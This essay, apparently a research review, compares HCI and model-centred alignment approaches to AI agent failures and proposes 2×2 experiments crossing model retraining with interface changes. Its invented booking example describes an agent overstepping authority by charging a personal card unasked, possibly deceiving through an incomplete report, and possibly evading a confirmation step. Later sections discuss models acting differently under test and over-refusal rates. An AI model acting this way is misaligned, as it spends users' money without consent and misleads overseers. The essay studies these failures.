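# Dividing research on AI failures between human-computer interaction and model-centred alignment

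## The two research traditions and the failures they study

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems, and its researchers test their ideas mainly on human participants. Model-centred alignment researchers try to give a trained AI model the intended goals and behaviour by changing or inspecting the model itself. Researchers in both fields want AI systems to do what people want, and both now work on chatbots, coding assistants, and agents, which plan, use software tools and act on a user's behalf. When an agent does something its user did not want, researchers from either field can usually offer an explanation and a repair. The explanations can all sound plausible, so anyone choosing between the repairs needs to know what researchers in each field can change.

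HCI researchers usually treat the model as fixed and change the interface. The interface is everything a person uses to instruct, watch, correct and check an AI system, such as the text box, a preview of the next action, a stop button and the final message. Alignment researchers usually change the model, and treat the user as fixed or as a source of training labels.

### What each tradition holds fixed

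*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, from the 2020 to 2024 proceedings of CHI, the flagship HCI conference. In 96 of them (63%), the researchers designed or built a system that ran on a language model. Only 15 (10%) studied the model itself, for instance by auditing its outputs or training data. 130 papers (85%) used or studied closed GPT models, whose weights and training data outsiders cannot inspect. A researcher who rents such a model can rewrite its prompt, wrap other software around it and redesign the screen, but can retrain it only as far as the vendor allows. Some papers in the sample did use retrained models, including one on a mental-health tool that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3.

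These figures suggest that HCI takes the model as given, but they cover only one conference and stop at 2024. Pang and colleagues also observed, in support of this interpretation, that many papers described their systems as modular, so that a better model could replace the current one later. They worry that this leaves the companies that develop the models responsible for the validity of the research.

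The alignment side has its own standard procedure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score any given response. They then adjust the original model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write this last step as

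$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model. In words: choose the parameters that make the average predicted score as high as possible. The hat on $\hat r$ matters, because nobody observes the true human judgement $r^*$ directly and the reward model only estimates it from labels. If raters mark up answers that agree with them, the same procedure can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

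The formula contains no user who reads the response and then acts. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumes preferences stay the same however the interaction goes, each output counts separately, and the reward depends only on the model's output, so the human appears mainly as a source of preference labels. They prefer a reward that depends at each step on what the person did, what the AI did and everything that came before. Their example is a developer who relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after a few wrong suggestions, and relaxes again when the assistant does well. Their paper is a research agenda based partly on a workshop of 70 people in September 2025.

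*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to treating preferences as stable enough to infer and then optimise, since interaction with a system also shapes what people come to want. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment researchers often regard the design of raters' interfaces as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the feedback. Standard RLHF also assumes that raters judge only the behaviour they are shown, but in the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

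Most of this description of alignment research comes from people who want the field to change, so it calls for some caution. But it does fit the objective used in RLHF, the most familiar alignment method. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review of more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning, describes the contrast more neutrally, as one between aligning AI to humans and helping humans adjust to AI.

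### Norman's gulfs, and three objectives for AI

HCI had a way of locating failures long before language models. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gaps between a person and a machine, which the field calls Norman's gulfs. The gulf of execution runs from the user's goals to the state of the machine, and to cross it the user has to turn an intention into commands that the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, and to cross it the user has to work out from the display whether the intended thing has happened.

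Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate mentally. The display has all the necessary information, but in the wrong form. The typical HCI repair is a gauge that shows the rate of change, which removes most of the work without changing the tank.

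A designer can narrow a gulf by bringing commands and displays closer to the user's own terms. Users can also cross it by practice, and Hutchins and colleagues warn against confusing the two. An expert in the text editor vi thinks "delete that word", the fingers type "dw", and the whole thing feels direct, yet the distance between the intention and the command is as large as it was for a beginner. (Something similar presumably holds for people who have learnt which prompts work.)

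They also distinguished interfaces where the user acts on visible objects from conversational interfaces, where the user talks to an intermediary about a hidden world and the system describes the results. An AI agent is mostly conversational, so its user may know only what the agent reports about its actions.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reworks the gulfs for systems whose users describe an outcome and leave the operations to the machine. It sets three objectives and illustrates them with a user who types "Write a TODO app" to a coding assistant.

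Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should do. If a user requests an app without specifying the programming language, platform or features, the assistant might reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user can then correct this plan. The assistant can also inform the user of its limits, for example by warning that it cannot write code in a language it never trained on.

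Process alignment is agreement on how the AI should do a task. For example, a coding assistant states which libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can inspect and change those choices.

Evaluation alignment means helping the user to verify and understand the result. The assistant might comment its code, or run the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Terry and colleagues treat understanding an output as a stronger requirement than verifying that it meets the user's aims. Even verification can be too difficult. They cite the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which twelve referees reviewed for four years before concluding that they could not certify it.

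Specification alignment corresponds roughly to the gulf of execution, and evaluation alignment to the gulf of evaluation. Process alignment relates to both, since a user may want to steer the work beforehand and audit it afterwards. Under the framework, model developers as well as interface designers can work on all three. Early language models followed instructions badly, and developers narrowed the gulf of execution by instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. Other systems ask the user clarifying questions. Terry and colleagues think it may be impossible to bridge any of the gaps completely for sufficiently advanced AI.

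They focus on an end user who works directly with an AI towards a specific goal. They expressly limit their coverage of AI safety, specification gaming (where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose), and malicious or deceptive AI, all of which they call "otherwise critical topics". These limits matter when using the framework to sort failures, because the assistant's description of the to-do app is useful only if the assistant then builds what it described, and its comments on the code help only if they are true. The three objectives are therefore a good guide to what a user needs from a cooperative system, but they provide no evidence that a better interface can cope with a model that pursues something else.

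### One booking, four explanations

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, give an example of how much this can matter. A user tells an agent, "Book my flight for the HCOMP conference." The agent finds a suitable flight and tries the company payment account, which has expired. Without asking, it then pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports only, "Your flight is booked. All set."

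Long and Chilton define alignment as an interactive process, though whether alignment is part of HCI is disputed. They treat this as a problem of authorisation, in which the agent took permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay. They may well be right, but the visible facts (a ticket, a charge on the wrong card and a cheerful message) also fit at least three other explanations.

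One explanation is that the user's request was underspecified, meaning that it left open something that mattered to the user. The user never said whose money the agent could spend or what it should do if the company account failed, and some human assistants would have used the card too. If this explanation is right, the agent would have respected a stated limit.

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. Elsewhere in their travel example, Long and Chilton imagine a user who, after several good bookings, says, "I now check only the summary, not the full itinerary." Suppose the airline's confirmation email named the card and the user never opened it. Overreliance explains why nobody caught the charge while the booking was still easy to cancel, but not why the agent used the personal card. Overreliance therefore always requires some other failure.

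The fault could also lie in what the model learnt. A misgeneralised goal is one that fitted the training situations but leads a capable model to pursue the wrong thing in new ones. If every training task came with a working payment method and the model was rewarded for completing the booking, then "complete the booking" and "complete the booking in a way the user would accept" would produce identical behaviour throughout training, and the reward would not favour either goal. The expired account would be the first situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. The agent is competent here, since it noticed the failed payment, found an alternative and got through the checkout.

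The last explanation is that the message was deceptive. Deception is model behaviour that systematically causes false beliefs in people where this serves an outcome the model pursues or was rewarded for. One terse report does not qualify, because the agent may simply write short summaries. An example that would qualify is an agent that was rewarded in training for bookings that users accepted without complaint, and came to omit the details that provoke complaints. This definition can be applied without settling whether a model has intentions. Deliberate concealment, where the agent leaves out any mention of the card because the user would object to it, is a stronger claim and would be hard to establish from messages alone. An investigator would also want evidence from the agent's reasoning or its internal workings.

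| Failure type | Where it arises | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | In the instruction | The agent stops and asks once the instruction says "company account only"; people who read the original wording disagree about what it permits |
| Overreliance | In the user's checking | Participants accept bookings with planted errors although the correct details are available to them |
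| Misgeneralised goal | In the goal the model learnt | Across new situations, the agent keeps completing bookings where completion and the user's wishes conflict, including where the instruction is clear |
| Deception | In what the model leads people to believe | Over many runs, the agent's reports depart from its action log mainly where an accurate report would put the booking at risk |

Only the test for overreliance needs human participants, though asking people how they read the original wording helps show whether the request was underspecified. The other evidence comes from rerunning the agent under altered conditions, and one run is rarely enough. If the agent obeys the instruction "company account only" and stops to ask, that supports the explanation that the original request was unclear. But the model may have learnt to respect explicit rules about payment and still push bookings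 through in ways that nobody thought to forbid, such as buying a non-refundable fare when the refundable ones have sold out.

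## Deciding which research a failure calls for

The four explanations of the flight booking point to different repairs. One could avoid choosing between them by holding that all the work belongs to a single field. Gilbert (2024) comes close to this view in *HCC Is All You Need*, arguing that alignment, in its sensible form, is a type of human-centred computing (HCC), an academic field that contains HCI.

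Gilbert sets aside the strand of alignment that grew up around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He focuses on the attempt to build systems that respect human intentions and values. This often turns into technical problems, such as learning a reward function that corresponds to what users want, but Gilbert thinks the goal is an old one. Researchers in human-centred computing have spent more than 40 years asking whom a technology is for, how designers can find out what those people want, how stable their wants are, and how anyone can tell whether the result is good for them. He would rather alignment researchers used the field's methods than reinvented them under new names.

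The paper is very short, and Gilbert also states the argument as an equation, apparently as a joke about the norms of machine-learning papers. In simpler notation, the core of the equation is a system $A^{*}$ that satisfies

$$A^{*} \in \arg\min_{A} \int_{W} \ell(A, w)\, dw$$

Here $W$ is the space of what people want, $w$ is one point in it, and $\ell$ measures how far an AI system $A$ falls short of $w$. The integral adds up the shortfalls, and the arg min picks out the systems with the smallest total. Gilbert counts finding such systems as HCC.

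The equation defines the system people should want, but the argument gives no method for obtaining it. Developers cannot search all possible systems for the best one. They train a model on a limited set of situations, and many different models can do equally well on those.

The alignment researchers Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system may pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learnt to go to the end instead. The designers knew what they wanted and the reward expressed it correctly, so further study of their wishes would not have helped.

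This reply still applies even though Gilbert excludes AGI, because Shah and colleagues found their examples in existing deep learning systems. But anyone who makes it has to grant much of Gilbert's view, because nobody can call a learned goal wrong without knowing the intended one, and that is hard to find out with real users. Gilbert seems right about the purpose of alignment, but wrong if he means that the existing methods of HCC are enough to achieve it. Researchers studying misgeneralised goals would still need to retrain and inspect models, even if their university housed them in an HCC department.

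A wrong diagnosis can also make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates models that act incompetently in new situations from models that competently pursue the wrong goal. A system might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions help if poor predictions are the problem, but if the scores are biased, they let the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. After more training in web navigation, a booking agent whose only goal is to complete the purchase would presumably complete more purchases with the wrong card.

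### Where a failure starts and where to stop it

Correctly diagnosing a failure does not settle where to fix it, although people often treat the two as one question. Baker and Haddon (1974) addressed the same confusion in injury research. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, they argued that the relative importance of the causes should not decide the choice of countermeasure, and that priority should go to whatever most reduces the losses. They reported that between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently started the crashes that killed them had been drinking. By their argument, that finding alone does not justify spending most of the money on changing drivers' behaviour. Airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road.

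They also insisted on counting costs. A measure that saves one life is not worth funding if the same money could save more lives elsewhere. For an AI failure, the equivalent question is which repair prevents the most harm per unit of cost, and that repair may not address the cause. If the booking agent has a misgeneralised goal, the cause is in the model, but the cheapest remedy may be to remove the personal card from the booking page.

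Baker and Haddon divided countermeasures by whether they act before, during or after the event. Retraining the agent and a clearer instruction both act before the payment, a confirmation step acts during it, and free cancellation within 24 hours acts after it. Free cancellation would reduce the loss without any research on models or interfaces.

They had evidence for preferring measures that work without anyone's cooperation. A well-made television campaign for seat belts, tested on one of two cable networks in the same community, did not increase belt use. Buzzers and warning lights had no substantial effect either. A lock that kept the car from starting until front-seat occupants had gone through a sequence involving the belts did better. Still, only about half of drivers in cars with the lock wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without it. A confirmation step is rather like the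 starter lock. Users have to do something to get past it, but they can click "yes" without reading.

The comparison with cars is limited because icy roads do not adapt to guardrails, whereas a capable agent set on completing the booking may find a way around the confirmation step, such as spending the user's air miles. A remedy applied close to the harm also protects only against harms that somebody foresaw. The confirmation step, for example, would do nothing about non-refundable fares. Investigators who know the cause of a failure can anticipate related ones, which is a good reason to look for the cause even when a simple remedy is available.

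Some of the debate over AI safety policy is about where to apply remedies. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on frontier models, which typically examines properties not tied to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. That is surely right, but it does not explain how to find the best place to intervene for a given failure.

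People can also agree about a cause and disagree about the remedy. For example, Ruiqi Zhong's *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* (2023) suggests that when human raters make mistakes, HCI researchers might improve the raters' set-up, while alignment researchers might worry more about models that learn to exploit the mistakes for higher ratings. Arguing about which field the problem belongs to would not show which remedy prevents more errors.

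### Crossing models with interfaces

An experiment can compare the repairs directly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the event without naming a cause. "The agent charged the personal card without the user's approval" will do. "The agent ignored the user's wishes" will not, because the user may never have expressed any.
2. List the candidate causes, and write down what each one predicts if the interface changes and if the model changes.
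3. Hold the model fixed and vary the interface.
4. Hold the interface fixed and vary the model.
5. Compare all the combinations, including the one with both repairs.

With two models and two interfaces, this gives four groups, an arrangement statisticians call a 2×2 factorial design. Medical researchers use it to test two treatments in one trial, since every patient contributes to the estimate for both. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, in which 82% used the design mainly for this efficiency and only 18% mainly to see how the treatments combined. For someone dividing a research budget, much of the design's value is in showing how the model and interface combine.

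Investigators first have to decide what counts as the model and what counts as the interface, which isn't obvious. Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, carries out tasks using its own web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of several layers of protection. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the card reports errors on 13% of standard tasks and serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%, and confirmations reduce these rates by 90%.

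The model's training may account for some of what looks like a very large interface effect. When OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a later model, it trained the new one on examples of when to ask for confirmation. The user may see the same question whether it comes from the model's training or from a rule in the surrounding software, but only the rule is sure to survive a change of model. For the experiment, "interface" should therefore mean what the software outside the model does.

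Replacing Operator's model was also an informal version of step 4. OpenAI kept its layered approach to safety and ran the same evaluations on the old and new versions. The share of acceptable requests that the agent wrongly refused fell from 0.30 to 0.13. These figures measure the effect of changing the model only approximately, because the layers include the model's own training. They don't show whether a different interface would have made the change unnecessary.

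In the flight booking example, in which every number is invented, participants ask an agent to book a flight. The investigators tell them that only company money may pay for it, but don't require them to tell the agent. Payment from the company account always fails. Any charge to the personal card counts as an unauthorised payment, even if the participant clicked through a warning. The old model caused the original complaint. The retrained model has had extra training on failed payments, in which the right response was to stop and ask. The plain interface shows only the agent's final message. With the other interface, when the agent reports a new payment method, the software holds the charge until the user approves it. The investigators randomly assign 1,600 bookings, 400 to each combination of model and interface.

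| Unauthorised payments (invented) | Plain interface | Interface that must confirm payment changes | Interface effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% (80 of 400) | 8% (32 of 400) | 12 points |
| Retrained model | 9% (36 of 400) | 3% (12 of 400) | 6 points |
| Model effect | 11 points | 5 points | |

The new interface prevents 12 unauthorised payments per 100 bookings with the old model, and 6 with the retrained one. Retraining prevents 11 per 100 on the plain interface, and 5 on the new one. If the team can afford only one repair, it has little reason to prefer either, because the difference between the rates they leave, 8% with the new interface and 9% with retraining, could easily be due to chance. It should probably choose the cheaper. If it has already installed the confirmation step, it should judge retraining by the 5 payments per 100 bookings it would still prevent, not by 11.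 If one research lead tested only the new interface with the old model, and another tested only retraining on the plain interface, each could truthfully claim to have removed more than half of the problem.

The table shows how well the remedies work, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The confirmation step works, but this does not show that its absence caused the payments. The success of retraining also does not prove that the old model had a misgeneralised goal, because the extra training may have taught it a sensible default for unclear requests. To separate these explanations, the investigators would also have to vary the instruction, for instance by having half the participants say "company account only".

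### How the two repairs combine

An interaction exists when the effect of one repair depends on whether the other is present. Here it is the difference between the two interface effects:

$$(0.20 - 0.08) - (0.09 - 0.03) = 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points. Subtracting the two model effects, 11 and 5, gives the same answer. All four percentages come from samples, so all four contribute error. For a proportion $p$ among $n$ bookings the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances add up even though some of the percentages enter with a minus sign. The standard error of the interaction is therefore

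$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.09 \times 0.91 + 0.03 \times 0.97}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.75 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 11.75 points. The data are compatible with repairs that overlap almost entirely and with repairs that hardly overlap at all. (This assumes independent bookings. If each participant made ten, the true interval would probably be wider.)

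The interface effects themselves are much clearer. The effect is 12 points with the old model (interval about 7 to 17) and 6 points with the retrained model (about 3 to 9). Each estimate has the error of two groups. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so it has the errors of both estimates. It is also smaller than the 12-point effect, because the subtraction removes what the two effects share.

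Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a balanced experiment, the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large, it is four times as hard to distinguish from zero. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably takes $4^2 = 16$ times the data. The multiplier depends on the effect sizes. In the booking example, the average interface effect is 9 points and the interaction is 6, so the multiplier is $(2 \times 9/6)^2 = 9$. If the invented rates were true, fewer than 90 bookings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, while the interaction would need about 750. With 400 per group, the chance of detecting the interaction would be only slightly better than even.

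With samples as small as 100 bookings per group and the same percentages, the data would not show any difference between the two models in how well the confirmation step works. The interval for the interaction, which is the difference between the step's effects with the two models, would run from about −5.5 to 17.5 points. But the step's effect would be statistically significant for the old model (an interval from 2.5 to 21.5 points) and not for the retrained one (from −0.5 to 12.5), so a hasty reader could easily make the mistake of concluding that the step works only with the old model. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons why so many studies appear to find interactions.

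The answer also depends on how one measures the effects. The confirmation step cuts unauthorised payments to 0.40 of their former rate with the old model (8/20) and to 0.33 with the retrained one (3/9). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.83 (95% interval about 0.40 to 1.76), where 1 would mean no interaction. If the step had the same proportional effect on both models, the two repairs together would leave 3.6% of bookings with an unauthorised payment, or about 14 in 400, compared with 12 in the table. On the ratio scale, then, the interaction nearly disappears and its direction reverses, with the confirmation step slightly more effective on the retrained model.

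Both descriptions are correct. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a medical methods paper, notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. In this example, for the effects to add up without interaction on the subtraction scale, the two repairs together would have to prevent 23 unauthorised payments per 100 bookings, when only 20 occur. The last group would then have a rate of −3%. Because a rate cannot be negative, at least 3 of the 6 points of interaction follow from the other three percentages alone, so testing whether the interaction is exactly zero is not very interesting here.

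The subtraction scale is usually better for dividing a budget because it shows how many unauthorised payments each repair would prevent. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* describes the same preference in public health, where the additive scale is considered better suited to allocating treatments, although guidelines suggest reporting both. The ratio scale may be better for predicting how the interface would perform with a third model that has a different failure rate. If that model made unauthorised payments in 2% of bookings, the interface could not reduce the rate by 12 points, but it could plausibly cut it to 0.8%.

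### When the model does not report the change

The confirmation step in the example depends on the agent reporting that the payment method has changed. If a different model paid with the personal card just as often but left the report blank, nothing would trigger that step. Unauthorised payments might still fall from 20% to 19% because a few participants notice something wrong themselves, an interface effect of about 1 percentage point (again an invented figure). With 400 bookings in each group, nobody could distinguish that effect from zero.

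The participants never saw the confirmation, but the investigators could easily miss this. The screen is the same one that previously prevented 12 unauthorised payments per 100, so they might pay for a study of better wording, believing that people ignore confirmations. Counting how often the confirmation appeared would reveal the problem at once.

In the crossed experiment, retraining the model only to report changes would leave the rate at 20% on the plain interface, since no software there acts on the report. On the confirming interface, it would restore the 12-point effect and lower the rate from 19% to 8%. Someone who tested each repair separately would find that retraining the model lowered the rate by 0 points and changing the interface lowered it by 1, and might well abandon both.

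Instead of relying on the model's report, the software could read the card number from the payment page and compare it with the company's account. Like the measures Baker and Haddon favoured, this does not need the agent's cooperation, though the user still has to read the warning. It is possible only where an independent record exists. A payment leaves one, but if an agent summarises forty hotel reviews and omits the bad ones, the user may have nothing to compare the summary with except the reviews. A blank report, like the terse message in the original booking, does not by itself prove deception, since the model may never have learnt to fill in that field.

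### Limits of the crossed experiment

Investigators mostly can't measure rare failures. If a group of 400 bookings contains no unauthorised payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or thousands of payments in a million such bookings. Comparing two repairs is harder still, because there may be no failures in either group. Investigators can raise the failure rate artificially, as in this example, where the company account is made to fail every time, but then they learn only how the repairs perform in situations they thought of.

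A model may also behave differently under test even if it does not recognise the test. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 300 pairs of situations that differed in a single fact, such as whether a policy permitted or prohibited an upload. The study had no human users. When asked to judge the proposed action, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 53.3% of the unsafe actions and only 0.4% of the safe ones. When asked what it would do next, it chose the unsafe action 89.2% of the time. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions as a judge but chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time as an agent.

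In a 2×2 follow-up experiment, they varied the framing of the choice and the actions available. All six models were more sensitive to the safety fact when the choice was presented as a checkpoint instead of a natural continuation of the task. The gap between how often each model took the action when it was safe and when it was unsafe grew by between 8.4 and 29.3 percentage points. The checkpoint version combined several cues, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The researchers also recorded only the first response, before any tool ran.

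In the crossed experiment, the model's behaviour can therefore change even though its weights are fixed. If the new interface also changes the model's input, for instance by telling it that a payment check is coming, some of the 12 points may come from the model being more careful rather than the user being better informed. Logging the payments the agent attempted, as well as those that went through, would help separate the two effects. For the same reason, a test that looks like a safety check may make the model seem more careful than it is in ordinary use. A model that deliberately behaves well when it detects a test would be a more serious problem, and showing that this is happening would require a different kind of evidence.

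Results from one model may be a poor guide to a future model, even where the two look alike. In the booking example, replacing the old model with the retrained one halves the benefit of the interface, from 12 points to 6, and the benefit almost disappears with a model that leaves its reports blank. Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M3, two of the models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested, had similar sensitivity as judges (73.2 and 70.6 points) and as agents choosing freely (42.0 and 40.1), yet they differed by 22 points when the only options were to take the proposed action or stop. A team that rents its model would have to rerun at least the two groups whenever the vendor replaces the model, which some vendors do several times a year.

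## Requests that are unclear or incomplete

Suppose 100 people type the same request to a booking agent, and 60 of them want the cheapest flight while 40 want the shortest journey. A model given only their words can satisfy at most 60 of them, however well it was trained. Doing better requires more information from the users, and somebody has to design a way for them to supply it. Underspecified requests therefore suit the methods of human-computer interaction.

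Sometimes the user doesn't know the missing information yet either. Long and Chilton point out that people may not know exactly what they want until they see what the system produces. A traveller who asks for a convenient flight may never have considered how much an extra hour in a taxi matters to them, and may work it out only when comparing two real itineraries. Such users aren't being careless, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language.

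The Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024, called for HCI research on this problem. In the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write that many real-world risks stem from misspecified user requests, and that researchers should develop ways for users and agents to interact that make harmful actions less likely. They don't estimate how many risks stem from such requests. "Misspecified" is broader than "underspecified" because it also covers requests that are complete but wrong.

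### What a model can guess

People's wishes overlap, so a model can often fill a gap correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with the standing prompts that developers write for applications. They consider one-off requests from end users less of a problem, because one satisfactory response is enough. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20. Three models answered the prompts, and automatic checks recorded which of the 20 requirements the answers met.

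In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, which apply only in some situations. On average, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy on it by 22.6%.

The models' correct guesses about unstated requirements also did not always carry over between versions. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with another version from the same family, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models struggled to follow many instructions at once. Their accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

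These models are now old, and current ones probably guess better, since o3-mini, the best guesser of those tested, did clearly better than Llama 3.3. But the improvement is in guessing what most people want, which would not help the 40 travellers who wanted the shortest journey. Developers also seem to be poor judges of what they need to say, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements from real developers' prompts even when the prompt omitted them.

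### Getting the missing information

An interface can help before the user types anything by showing what the system can do. Terry and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty of instructing AI systems to a lack of affordances, which are design elements that show what is possible, like the icons and menus in ordinary software. An empty text box has almost none. A traveller who doesn't know that the agent can consider ground transport has no reason to mention it. Chatbots often display example requests, but a general-purpose model can do so many things that users learn little about its limits from a few examples. Terry and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

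An agent can restate a request in more specific terms. In another of Long and Chilton's travel examples, a user at Columbia University in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a daytime flight from LaGuardia for under 400 dollars would work, and explains that LaGuardia is closer to the university than the other airports. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least 100 dollars. The example draws on research into grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. That research distinguishes acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. "I'll find you something affordable" would only acknowledge the request, while "under 400 dollars" is evidence because the user can see whether it's wrong. A restatement can also expose a request that was complete but mistaken,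 so it helps with the wider problem that the Columbia Convening described.

Restating works best when one interpretation is much more likely than the others. Otherwise the agent may do better to ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking anything. A user who happened to want that would have been happiest with CodeLlama, which is part of why questions are hard to reward.

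Some gaps appear only once the work is under way. In the original flight booking, neither the user nor the agent knew at the start that the company account had expired, so the agent needed to pause before paying. Long and Chilton distinguish the authority to do a task from the authority to choose the means, which the agent had confused. An agent can be quite sure which flight a user wants but have no authority to choose whose money pays for it, or it can have full authority to pick a seat without knowing which one the user would like. They conclude that an agent should decide whether to act, ask or pause based on the limits of its authority as well as its uncertainty.

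Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, built an agent that operates on-screen software and pauses when the user has a choice to make. They studied it with blind and low-vision people. The agent could only halt or proceed, but participants' preferences were more varied. Some steps required an immediate stop, while routine operations could continue uninterrupted. The researchers therefore propose scoring each step and adjusting the threshold for a pause to the user and the context, so that a payment dialog would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling would. They have not yet tested this, but they found the need for it by studying people using the agent, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

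If the agent stores the answers it gets, it can ask fewer questions later, but it can also repeat one misunderstanding many times. Long and Chilton describe how the 100-dollar rule about JFK might become a default and still apply on a trip where a short taxi ride matters more. Permission to use a personal card once might likewise become a habit if the agent keeps proposing the card and the user keeps accepting. They propose letting users see and edit what the agent has stored, and having the agent check at sensible moments, for instance by offering to switch back when the company account works again. The agent should also make clear when it has not saved a preference, so that the user doesn't expect it to remember.

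Long and Chilton's position paper uses invented examples. It gives good reasons to expect these mechanisms to work, but the evidence about asking clarifying questions comes from experiments on coding agents.

### Coding agents with and without a chance to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. An agent has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check the result. Human annotators had already confirmed that the issues contained enough information. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a vague summary, without details such as error messages and code snippets.

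They then compared three conditions, in which the agent received the full issue, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user it could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full issue and the locations of the files that needed changing. It answered "I don't have that information" when asked about anything else.

All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask, up to 74% more than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the prompt in this experiment required the agents to ask, and they almost never did so without an explicit prompt.

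In another experiment, the researchers randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. They tried three wordings, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. With the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4 asked unnecessary questions about 3% of the full issues and failed to ask about 18% of the summaries. Llama 3.1 asked about 93% of the full issues, so its questions were almost useless as a sign that anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. DeepSeek-V2 failed to ask about 31% of the summaries with the neutral wording and 94% with the strongest. An interface designer who adds "please ask if anything is unclear" to the prompt can't assume it will help.

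The models also differed in what they asked. An agent can find out which file to change by reading the code, but only the user can say how the program should behave. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there, with about four questions per issue. When the prompt forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask, it used about six questions and gained little more information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the user often did not know.

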